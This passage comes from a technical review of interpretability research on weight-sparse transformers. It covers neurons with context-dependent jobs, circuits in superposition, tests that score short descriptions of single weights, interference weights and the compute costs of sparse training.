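The single-weight tests also avoid the problem, because they remove one weight and leave the rest of the model in place. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in sparse models had a reliable short description, a higher share than among all nonzero weights. Their dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large. The evidence for clearer individual connections therefore doesn't depend on pruned circuits. There is much less direct evidence about whole neurons and channels, and it comes mainly from the few nodes that Gao and colleagues inspected on ordinary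 text.

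## Units that do different jobs in different contexts

A neuron could respond to one thing in Python code and something unrelated in fiction, and a test that used only Python would make it look monosemantic. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) imagine a model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Because the two kinds of text rarely mix, the model can represent 200 features with 100 neurons and use the surrounding text to tell which of a neuron's two features is present.

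### Why the two jobs barely interfere

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two problems that arise when features A and B share a unit. In alternating interference, only one feature is present and the network has to determine which. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network has to detect both, which they argue is much harder with common activation functions. Independent features seldom occur together if they are rare, as in the earlier one-neuron example, and features that belong to different kinds of text never do.

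The network still has to tell A from B. Suppose the shared neuron h is 1 when either feature is present, and another unit c is 1 in Python and 0 in fiction. Two later neurons can separate the features:

A = ReLU(h + c − 1)

B = ReLU(h − c)

In Python, A equals h and B is zero, and in fiction the values are swapped. Trained models have units that could play the role of c. In dense language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are active almost only in French text or in Go code. One responds to the keyword "return" only in Go, although many programming languages use that keyword.

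Sharing a single neuron saves neurons but requires more weights, because each later neuron needs an extra weight to read c. Sharing a long chain of units can save weights as well. Suppose each of two jobs passes a value through seven units connected by six weights. Two separate chains need 12 weights. A shared chain needs six weights, plus two weights and a bias to separate the results at the end, for a total of nine parameters. A limit on weights could therefore encourage reuse when two contexts call for the same sequence of steps.

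### Circuits that share neurons

*Circuits in Superposition*, by Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), applies this idea to whole circuits. It treats a large network as a collection of small networks, each with its own task, and assumes that few tasks are active on any one input. The simplest design assigns each small-network neuron to a random neuron in the large network. This works only if one task runs at a time, because two active tasks that share a neuron would give it conflicting inputs. To run several tasks at once, Bushnaq and Mendel make several copies of each small-network neuron and average them.

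Their calculation of how errors build up over several layers turned out to be wrong. The corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, considers T circuits with d neurons per layer in a network with D neurons per layer. If at most z circuits are active at once, the largest number that fits is roughly

T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 neurons per layer and circuits that are ten neurons wide, giving each circuit its own neurons allows 100 circuits. The formula gives 10,000 if one circuit is active at a time, 400 if five are active and 100 if ten are active. Sharing is therefore most useful when the circuits' contexts exclude each other.

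The advantage may need very wide layers. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-written weights. According to a comment on the paper, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit, and D is the width of the layer. Circuits have to share neurons only when Td is larger than D. Both conditions can hold only if the layer is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit, so a layer of 2,000 neurons would benefit only if its circuits were narrower than eight neurons.

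The copies also require more weights, nine times as many if each small neuron has three copies and each copy receives input from all the copies of its input neurons. A limit on weights should therefore discourage sharing between circuits that are active together. Circuits that are never active together could share neurons without copies, as long as a context signal keeps the inactive circuits off. Without that signal, a shared neuron sends its activity along the weights of every circuit it belongs to. The largest errors in the corrected construction arise in a similar way, when activity spills into inactive circuits and returns as noise in the next layer.

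Sparse connections don't rule out this kind of sharing. *Circuits in Superposition 2* requires each circuit to use only a small fraction of the neurons, because every connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. It also mentions preliminary experiments in which small trained networks developed sparse connections only when their inputs were noisy. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) think it highly unlikely that circuits in real models avoid sharing weights, since that would limit how many circuits a model could hold. These arguments are about networks in general, and none of the three works examines a weight-sparse transformer.

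### What a narrow test misses

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a narrow test can mislead. They searched dense models for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "prime factors", and compared each phrase with word pairs that contain only one of its words. Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

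Looking only at a neuron's strongest responses can be just as misleading. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The single-task prompts that Gao and colleagues used to find circuits have the same limitation. Comparing a neuron before and after pruning, as Drori did, also wouldn't reveal a second job that never comes up in the task's prompts.

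### When several responses count as one job

A neuron can respond to many things and still have one job. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if the things it responds to share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if those things are unrelated, such as dice and poetry. One neuron they studied seemed to detect the titles of research papers, but these accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section titles, so the neuron responded to more than paper titles but wasn't obviously polysemantic.

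They acknowledge that this distinction is subjective. A workable criterion is that a neuron has one job if a short description covers the contexts that activate it, and few others, without listing them separately. A neuron described by "numbers" would have one job, while one that needs the description "dice or poetry" would have two. Inputs that only keep the neuron off don't count as extra jobs, because they help determine when it turns on.

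### Scoring a description of one weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study of individual weights is the closest thing to a systematic test for context-dependent jobs in weight-sparse transformers, because it uses a broad body of text instead of a single task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim score each rule f that the language model writes for a weight using four measurements of the loss:

- L₀, with the model intact
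- L₁, with the weight removed everywhere
- L_f, with the weight present only where the rule applies
- L_g, with the weight present only where the rule does not apply

They then calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_g − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

Recovery is the share of the weight's benefit that returns when the weight is active only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is active only where the rule doesn't apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a rule passes if its score is at least 0.75. A rule that picked half of the text at random would score about 0.5.

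The published percentages differ because they come from different versions of this test. The next table gives the ranges for the two sparse and two dense models.

| What the figure counts | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | 21.4–37.3% | 12.0–13.2% |
| Weights that pass on one new sample | 17.2–35.3% | 5.0–9.0% |
| Weights that pass reliably across ten new samples | 9.6–15.0% | 0.4–1.5% |

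The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates for one new sample, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The abstract of the longer paper gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the three measures. The strictest rates are best here, because a description of a weight's job should hold on more than one sample.

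A weight can pass even if it has more than one job. Suppose 80% of a weight's benefit comes from closing brackets and 20% comes from something unrelated. A rule about closing brackets has a recovery of 0.8 and an inverse of 0.2, so it scores 0.8 and passes. If the split is 60% to 40%, the same rule scores 0.6 and fails. The same weight could therefore pass on one sample and fail on another because the mix of text changed.

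A rule can also cover unrelated jobs by listing them. Most rules in the study check a single token, and one checks whether that token is "th", "ode" or "b". Such a rule may accurately predict when the weight matters, but it doesn't identify anything the tokens have in common.

### A digit neuron

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also examined a few neurons one weight at a time. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' Python model responds mostly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The language model found a separate rule for each weight. Some rules pick out numbers with one, two or three digits, and others are more general.

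By the criterion above, these are parts of one job. "Numbers" covers the contexts that activate the neuron, and the input weights divide them up by length. Each weight comes from a different residual channel, so the neuron may be combining several narrower signals into a broader one. A few of the nine weights have effects too small to measure reliably, so their rules are weak evidence either way.

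### A speech-verb neuron

The second neuron is in Drori's sparse model of simple English stories. It responds to verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said". It has 86 nonzero input weights, of which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. They sorted these into five roles:

| Role | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Activate the neuron on speech verbs | 6 |
| Suppress it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed" | 3 |
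| Suppress it on "would" and "could" | 1 |
| Respond to commas and full stops | 7 |
| Respond to narrower patterns, such as the word "as" | 3 |

The neuron mostly has one job, and the five roles belong to its weights. Suppressing it on "thought" and "believed" helps it distinguish speech verbs from similar ones. The punctuation weights help explain why its input is strongly negative on "is" and "are", which tend to come shortly after a comma or full stop in these stories.

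Those negative inputs have little effect on later layers. The neuron's input averages about −2 and can fall to about −7, but the GELU turns both values into outputs between −0.05 and 0, so later layers receive nearly the same output for "is" as for ordinary text. When a speech verb produces an input of 3.5, the output is also about 3.5.

The three narrower patterns are harder to classify. One is a physical-action verb, which doesn't fit the description "speech verbs". The rule for "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list it among the strongest results, but they warn that a recovery above 1 can come from measurement error when a weight has a very small effect. If the numbers are accurate, the weight slightly worsens predictions outside the contexts the rule describes.

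The other 66 weights could give the neuron a rare second job. Their effects were too small to measure, but the method averages effects over all the text. If removing a weight raised the loss by 1 on one token in two million, the average would rise by only 0.0000005, which is too small for the study to detect. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the neuron has one common job, but it doesn't exclude rare ones.

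### Weights in the string-closing circuit

The third case is a weight in the circuit that closes strings with the correct quotation mark. The weight makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote while the string is still open. The best rule scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could also refer to the eight tokens before it. The current token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string.

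The weight does one job that depends on context, so it doesn't need unrelated descriptions for strings and other code. The result also shows that a weight can fail the test because the rules are too simple, even if its job is easy to state.

The circuit's double-quote neuron is similar to the digit neuron. The rules for its input weights, not all of which passed, describe strings in assignments, dictionary entries, documentation strings and double-quoted text in general. Double quotes appear in all of these, so the weights outside the circuit don't seem to give the neuron an unrelated job.

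None of the three cases clearly shows a neuron with unrelated jobs. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim presented them as worked examples, and each neuron already had a simple overall description, so these cases don't show how often a randomly chosen neuron has only one job.

In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) labelled the positive and negative activations of each neuron in Gao and colleagues' model separately. One neuron seems to have two roles, since its most positive activations are on the keyword "for" and its most negative are on the function name "sorted". A token can't be both, so the neuron could represent them with opposite signs and little interference.

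If they measured the activations before the GELU, "sorted" may only turn the neuron off, as "is" does for the speech-verb neuron, rather than give it a second job. The announcement doesn't specify where they measured them, and it warns that the work hasn't been fully validated.

### Connections that a circuit doesn't use

If a task uses only a few of a unit's many connections, the others may serve different jobs. Gao and colleagues counted the connections between the main parts of three circuits and the rest of the model.

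| Circuit | Parts counted | Edges | Edges per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Counting brackets, main description | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Counting brackets, parts left out | 59 | 1,217 | 21 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |

In the string circuit, 32 of the 41 edges have no role in the task. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges, but its simplified diagram shows four. Gao and colleagues think the bracket circuit would probably be hard to trace without data from the task.

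The unused edges don't prove that these units have other jobs. A unit that tracks whether the current token is inside a string may send that information to dozens of later neurons, so it can have many outgoing edges and still represent one thing. Incoming edges are more informative because they determine what a unit responds to, but the counts combine both directions. Several incoming edges can also serve a single job, as the digit neuron shows. Some unused edges may have no job and remain only because of the rule against dead neurons.

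Some of the extra connections in the bracket circuit seem redundant. Two attention layers write to the channel that tracks nesting depth. Gao and colleagues replaced the later layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier one and tested the model on its whole training distribution. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The copy preserved about 83% of the later layer's effect, which suggests that both layers mostly do the same job in every context. The remaining 17% could come from a different job or from a more complex version of the same one.

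This check was worthwhile because treating several units as one and rescaling the result can hide superposition if the units are not redundant.

### The weights without a reliable description

Most of the nonzero weights tested in the two sparse models have no reliable short description. Some of them probably do several unrelated jobs, but a weight can also lack a short description for other reasons.

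The most obvious limitation is that the rules only cover nearby tokens. They can refer to tokens up to eight places away, and few refer to any beyond two or three, so a weight that matters throughout a long function could have one simple job and still fail the test.

The test text may also be a poor match for the Python model. OpenAI didn't release the training data, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a public collection of Python code. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary Python code contains many words the model hadn't learned, which made the model's strongest activations hard to interpret, so they simplified the code before labelling the neurons. Some weights may therefore seem to do strange jobs because the model is reacting to unfamiliar words.

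Other weights may do nothing useful. In their small dense transformer, Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of effective weights that influenced the predictions least, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. They also found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Those weights connect parts of a dense model through a narrow residual stream, so the figures don't apply directly to weight-sparse models. A limit on nonzero weights should leave less room for useless ones, since each takes the place of a weight that could reduce the loss.

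Researchers should be able to separate some of these explanations by letting each weight have two rules. If one rule fails but two short, unrelated rules together account for the weight's effect on new text, the weight probably has two jobs. If a single rule works once it can refer to more distant tokens, the original rules were too limited. Researchers could test whole neurons in the same way by removing a neuron's output instead of a single weight. For a fair estimate, they would need to choose the neurons at random and include text from many contexts, with extra samples from rare contexts.

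## Other places where features can be shared

Neurons that are easy to interpret don't necessarily account for everything that passes through a layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, ran into this problem when they designed an activation function to make features line up with neurons. They replaced the GELU with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax turns these inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with a disproportionately large share for the largest inputs. A single strong neuron therefore keeps most of its activity, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

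On its own, this function seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization step after the SoLU removed this loss in performance. The step subtracts the average of the layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation.

Evaluators looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons was about 35% with the standard design and 60% with SoLU. In models with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, at 33% and 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs,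 so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

### Small activations

The normalization step can also undo what the SoLU does. Suppose four neurons receive (1, −1, 1, −1). The SoLU shrinks this pattern to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and normalization turns it back into (1, −1, 1, −1). If 1,000 neurons receive the same alternating pattern, the SoLU leaves no activation above 0.002, but normalization still restores the pattern in full. If one of the 1,000 neurons instead receives an input of 10, that neuron dominates the standard deviation, and the pattern comes out about 4,500 times weaker.

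Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used this loophole. They thought that features with their own neurons dominate the layer when present, and that features spread over many neurons pass through when those dominant features are absent. One of the researchers checked a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand passages that activated it. After normalization, weak activations were much more likely than strong ones to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded. The team later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially in models designed to make those activations clean.

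Korznikov and colleagues point out that the SoLU can mask polysemantic neurons without eliminating them. Their own model sets all but 8 neurons per layer to exactly zero. This prevents this kind of masking within a layer, because rescaling a zero still gives zero.

Gao and colleagues' transformers only partly prevent features from being shared in the residual stream. When a layer reads the stream, it rescales all the channels and then keeps the largest quarter. If no channel is strongly active, rescaling can amplify weak signals, and up to 512 of the 2,048 channels can pass them on.

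Kurtosis, their measure of sparsity in the residual stream, is not sensitive to weak signals. Suppose the channel in the earlier example, which has one feature on 2% of inputs and a kurtosis of 48, also carries a second feature on the other 98%, as a value of 0.05 or −0.05. The kurtosis is still 38, although the channel carries information about an unrelated feature almost all the time. Their random sample of channels might not reveal the second feature either, because it shows text from the top and bottom 5% of each channel's activity.

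### Features in the strength of a signal

A node can also carry information in how strongly it is active. In the bracket-counting circuit, residual channel 1249 is more strongly active when lists are nested more deeply. A later attention head converts this strength into a yes-or-no signal. The head has an attention sink, a fixed score that draws attention away from the tokens. Outside lists and in simple lists, the sink takes most of the attention, so the head writes almost nothing. The tokens get most of the attention in a nested list, and the head then writes a signal favoring two closing brackets.

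The depth channel can be described as one feature with three values or as two binary features. Let a be 1 inside any list and b be 1 inside a nested list. Ignoring scale, the channel's value is h = a + b, which is 0, 1 or 2. Later neurons can recover both features exactly, since b = ReLU(h − 1) and a = ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 1). Few people would call this channel polysemantic, because depth is a natural quantity. But a neuron's activation strength can also distinguish unrelated features, as in the earlier neuron with weights of 1 and 2.

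A limit on weights might encourage such codes, because it restricts the number of weights but not how much information each one passes on. Ten neurons that use the depth need ten weights to read it from one channel, but 20 if a and b have separate channels.

Gao and colleagues' test with two values per node measures how much their circuits depend on activation strength. They replaced each activation with a low value ℓ or a high value r, whichever was closer. To find a node's starting values, they tried cutoffs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along its observed range. For each cutoff, they averaged the activations on each side, and they kept the pair of averages that hurt performance least. They then phased in the two-value restriction and measured the loss on the task. Every circuit had about the same loss before the restriction, so the final loss indicates how well each one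 works with two values per node.

For a fixed total number of weights, sparser models generally did worse on this test but had smaller circuits. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant tended to improve test performance and make circuits smaller.

We would expect this pattern if sparse models compensate for having fewer nodes and connections by putting more information into the strength of each node. A node with three equally common levels can carry about 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a node with two. But the evidence for compensation is weak, because the results were very noisy and there are at least two other explanations.

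Larger circuits may tolerate rounding better. If a decision depends on the sum of 16 similar nodes with independent rounding errors, the relative error is a quarter of what it would be with one node. Denser models could therefore do better on this test even if their nodes encode features the same way.

Some nodes also need a continuous range of values for reasons unrelated to sharing. Gao and colleagues found attention keys that grow steadily through the text, which makes a head favor recent tokens. Most of their models have no built-in signal for a token's position, so the models may have to construct one this way.

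Passing the test also doesn't rule out sharing. For example, a node that is 1 when either of two unrelated features is present, and 0 otherwise, works perfectly with two values. A better test of compensation would compare circuits of equal size and count the distinct levels each node uses on ordinary text. Researchers would then have to check whether those levels measure one quantity, such as depth, or represent unrelated features.

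### Features across a few nodes

The small amount of superposition that Gao and colleagues think may be advantageous would be spread across groups of a few nodes.

For example, four channels can hold six features if each feature writes to a different pair of channels. A later neuron reads a feature by adding its two channels, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. If only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other five readings are 0, so the six features are distinguishable even though each channel responds to three of them. This scheme fails when two features that share no channel are present together, because all four channels are then on and every reading is 1.

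This arrangement uses two fewer channels than giving each feature its own, but it takes 12 weights to write the features and 12 to read them, instead of six and six. A limit on weights should therefore keep such groups small.

A simplified description of a circuit can hide this kind of sharing. Suppose two nodes both carry feature A, and the second also carries feature B. If B never appears in the task's prompts, someone could delete the second node, double the strength of the first, and get a circuit that works just as well. The description would then leave out B and make it look as if A had its own node.

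Gao and colleagues warn about this because they simplified the bracket-counting circuit in a similar way. Two successive attention layers write to channel 1249, and the researchers wanted to remove the second layer's contribution and scale up the first. They first checked that the two contributions rise and fall together across the whole training distribution as well as on the task. They also found that one head in the second layer repeats the first layer's calculation and another copies the result.

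In the full model, setting the second contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of the first raised the loss by 0.0007. They concluded that the second layer mainly amplifies the first and that the channel is unlikely to be in cross-layer superposition, where the contributions of successive layers jointly hold several features.

The remaining 0.0007 is small compared with 0.004, but it is nearly five times the entire loss from removing the query in the string-closing circuit of another of their models. It could also be an average of large errors on rare text, such as an extra loss of 0.7 on one token in a thousand. The check therefore makes it unlikely that most of the second contribution serves another feature, but it doesn't rule out a rare one.

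A channel could also represent different things at different depths. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a layer could cancel what an earlier one wrote to a channel and write a different feature there. Gao and colleagues treat the channel's reads and writes at each layer as separate nodes, so one could detect the change by inspecting those nodes, but not by giving the whole channel a single label.

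### Connections that nobody needs

A narrow residual stream can link unrelated units, as in the earlier example of "IN" and "utions". If one unit writes to the stream along direction d and another reads along direction e, the effective weight between them is the dot product e · d. This weight is nonzero whenever d and e are not orthogonal. If the resulting connection serves no purpose, the weight is called an interference weight.

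In their 2025 toy model, Olah and colleagues reinterpret the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* as a circuit meant only to copy each feature to itself. Ideally, each feature's weight to itself would be 1 and all other weights would be 0. But when five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, the circuit has 20 unwanted weights besides the five wanted ones, ten of about 0.31 and ten of about −0.81.

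An interference weight can be defined as the difference between the observed weight and the weight the model would have if it did not need to compress its features, or as any weight whose removal leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. To see which weights are accidental, researchers trained the same model from two random starts, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were large and positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

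In that model, picking the largest weights mostly found the useful ones. This failed when Olah and colleagues gave a network a more complicated circuit to imitate, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, because some interference weights were as large as useful ones. Large interference weights can also be harmless if they connect features that never appear together. When the features came from two sets that never appeared together, the weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very negative.

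Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 channels. They wrote out every effective weight between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total. They then measured how much each weight affects the model's predictions and, for a sample of the weights, whether removing each one lowers or raises the loss.

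The weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, has about a thousand times less effect on the predictions than the most influential weights from "IN". Other parts of the model usually outweigh it. Across the model, the most influential weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

The network remained complex after interference weights were removed. Keeping the most influential 15% of the effective weights raised the loss by 0.07, and keeping only 1%, about as many as the original model has parameters, damaged performance badly. Nearly half of a random sample of weights helped on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, which is still more than twice the original model's parameter count. Some of the features they used were still polysemantic, and they suspect that a better choice of features would give a sparser network.

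### Whether sparse weights would remove them

If two units share no channel, the direct effective weight between them is exactly zero. Sparse weights should therefore remove many interference weights, but a short calculation shows that the remaining ones can be larger.

Suppose that each unit writes to or reads from c of the stream's n channels, chosen at random, with weights of equal size and random sign. If its direction has length 1, each weight has size 1/√c. Two units share c²/n channels on average, and each shared channel contributes 1/c or −1/c to the effective weight. The average squared effective weight is therefore

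(c²/n) × (1/c²) = 1/n

The number of connections per unit cancels out. The table gives the results for 2,048 channels, the width of most of Gao and colleagues' models. The last column is the root mean square of the nonzero effective weights.

| Channels used by each unit | Pairs of units with a shared channel | Typical size of their effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 4% | 0.11 |
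| 45 | 64% | 0.03 |
| 2,048 (dense) | 100% | 0.02 |

Random sparsity thus concentrates the same total interference in fewer connections. Widening the stream does reduce total interference, and going from 256 to 2,048 channels cuts the average squared weight by a factor of eight. Here too, weight sparsity could help mainly by making wider streams practical.

Training doesn't have to choose channels at random, though, and a few large errors may be easier to remove than many small ones. When each unit has four connections, moving one weight can eliminate a harmful connection. This is harder when two features must share a channel, because every neuron that reads the channel for one feature also receives the other. The neuron can cancel the unwanted feature only by using another weight to read it elsewhere. A sparse model should therefore still have interference weights wherever unrelated features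 share channels.

If Gao and colleagues' models had few harmful connections between tokens, sparse weights would not necessarily be the reason. Most of these models have as many channels as tokens (2,048 of each), whereas Turner and colleagues' model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 channels. Gao and colleagues' models also have a dense table of token pairs, which can directly correct a bad prediction like "utions" after "IN". Connections that pass through neurons would be a better test, because the table can't correct them in every context.

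Another approach makes the effective weights sparse instead of the original ones. Drori (*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, 2025) trained replacement features for Pythia-70m, a small dense language model, and learned which connections between them to keep. This method targets interference weights directly, but it still used the original model's attention patterns.

The early results were ambiguous. In the version Drori examined most closely, the typical feature still had about 100 incoming connections, and many features never activated. Of the 12 features in the published examples, 11 had at least a tentative description and the other had no discernible pattern.

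Restricting connections revealed another problem. A later feature that depends on whether the text mentions an animal may have to connect to separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and so on, because no single "animal" feature exists. It can therefore need hundreds of connections even if none of them is interference. Drori suggests training dictionaries that learn both broad and specific features, but notes that the problem may be fundamental to this way of extracting features.

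## What separate units cost

In Gao and colleagues' transformers, setting more weights to zero at a fixed total size shrank circuits but raised the loss, whereas widening a model with the same number of nonzero weights shrank circuits and lowered the loss. Smaller circuits therefore seem to require either a higher loss or more total weights, but not more nonzero weights.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, found a similar gain in much larger experiments that measured only the loss. They trained text and image transformers with up to 87.5% of the weights at zero, and fitted the loss L with the formula

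L = [a(1 − S)^b + c] / N^β + (g/D)^γ + e

where S is the share of weights that are zero, N is the number of nonzero weights and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed N and D, a higher S lowers the loss, but the bracket never falls below c. A nonzero weight in a sparse model is thus worth more than one in a dense model, but only up to a limit. The total number of weights is N/(1 − S), which has no limit. At extreme sparsity, a model needs many more zeros for almost no further gain.

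More sparsity can also increase the loss. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw a slightly higher loss when only one weight in 64 was nonzero, presumably because of imperfect pruning and optimization. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a limited amount of text had the lowest loss when about half their weights were zero. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues have one nonzero weight in a thousand, far outside the range of either formula.

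### Why splitting neurons looks cheap

Kong and colleagues improved accuracy by splitting neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed. This is consistent with the higher loss in sparser transformers, because Gao and colleagues also found an improvement under that condition. Both studies found that removing weights at a fixed width makes a model perform worse.

Kong and colleagues also used much milder sparsity, splitting each neuron into only two or four parts, and their gains almost vanished in wider networks. On hardware that processes zeros like any other number, a split network takes at least as much computation as a dense network with twice as many neurons, and the dense network was more accurate on CIFAR-100. They acknowledge that any practical speedup depends on software for sparse matrices and on the overhead of handling the additional activations.

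Leaving parts of the model dense may avoid some of the loss from sparse weights. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Drori's design, with sparse inner layers and a dense output layer, loses less capability than a fully sparse one. But a dense output layer can read features spread over many channels without using any of the limited weights, which removes one reason to keep features separate.

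*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes many of a finished model's attention connections while keeping its original loss. This training restricts which tokens exchange information, but it doesn't limit how many features share a neuron.

### Where the compute goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. They don't say how much each cause contributes, but multiplying by zeros could explain most of the difference. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero and the hardware processes every weight, the model needs a thousand times as much compute as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights.

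Skipping the zeros is difficult on current graphics processors. These chips do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once. Scattered nonzero weights don't form useful blocks, so a program that skips the zeros has to use slower, general-purpose units. On Nvidia's H100, the Tensor Cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the other units about 60 trillion. Each nonzero weight therefore takes at least 16 times as long to process in a sparse multiplication as in a dense one.

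The gap is larger in practice. Gao and colleagues found the general-purpose units faster only when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. If the two methods are equally fast at 1%, each nonzero weight takes about 100 times as long to process as a weight in a dense matrix. With one weight in a thousand nonzero, skipping the zeros would make a multiplication ten times faster, but it would still take 100 times as long as multiplying by a smaller dense matrix with the same number of nonzero weights.

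More regular patterns help only a little. Tensor Cores can exploit matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this at most doubles their speed. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents software for irregular sparsity that speeds up running models with billions of parameters by up to 20.5% and training them by up to 21.9%. Gao and colleagues argue that even custom chips could not close the gap, because routing each weight separately requires wiring, which takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic.

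Better hardware alone would not remove all the compute and memory that training uses for zero weights. Each training step needs three large multiplications per weight matrix: one for the layer's output, one for the gradient of its inputs and one for the gradient of its weights. Sparse weights can speed up the first two. The weight gradient, however, is the product of two dense matrices, and the training method uses all of it to decide which weights to keep. If all three multiplications take the same amount of compute, reducing the first two to zero would cut the total only by a factor of three. The optimizer also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and Gao and colleagues' attempts to store fewer of them made training worse.

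The gradual change from dense to sparse also takes a lot of computation. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to 0.1% over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even on a chip that skipped every zero, training would then take about 250 times as much computation as training a dense model with the final number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues spread the decline over 80% of training for their largest and sparsest models, which raises the multiple to about 400.

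This may be avoidable, since Gao and colleagues reached a similar final loss in some experiments where they made the weights sparse within the first few steps. Wu and colleagues kept sparsity constant from the start, and their sparse models matched dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer operations, counting only operations on nonzero weights. But at least one weight in 16 was nonzero in the models they used to fit their formula.

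The dense phase also makes it harder to compare models that end with the same number of nonzero weights. *The Journey Matters* (2025) derives a rule that replaces model size with the average number of parameters during training. A wider model that starts dense has a higher average, so its lower loss may come partly from weights that were removed during training.

Dead neurons probably explain less of the inefficiency. Gao and colleagues say that dead neurons make training less efficient, but don't say by how much. In the sparsest and widest of Korznikov and colleagues' models, which limit activations instead of weights, 23% of the neurons were dead. A similar share in weight-sparse models would be a small loss compared with a factor of 100. Gao and colleagues also suspect that their method doesn't search efficiently for the best set of connections, which could matter more.

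Scaling the method up would require more compute and a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is still an unsolved problem. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to match the capabilities of the best dense ones. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in the hope that larger dense models contain similar circuits. Another option is to train a sparse model to imitate a dense one only on one narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

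### Compressing separate neurons into a narrow layer

The extra resources needed to separate neurons can also be measured in neurons instead of compute. Korznikov and colleagues' children's-story model has 8,192 neurons in each layer, eight times the 1,024 with which an ordinary dense model reached the same loss.

From 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. The required width grows slowly over this range, but their widest layers contained dead neurons, which suggests that extra width eventually becomes harder to use.

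Their compression experiment shows how such a layer fits into 1,024 ordinary neurons. The narrow layer (the student) imitated the middle layer of the sparse model (the teacher), which has sparse activations but not sparse weights. The student's normalized error of 0.078 measures how closely it copies the layer. It doesn't measure how much worse the language model would predict text with the copy in place.

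When a given teacher neuron was active, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the student's average activity. There were eight teacher neurons for every student neuron, so each student neuron should help represent about 160 teacher neurons, close to the measured 150. Teacher neurons that were often active together tended to use the same student neurons, so the sharing was not random.

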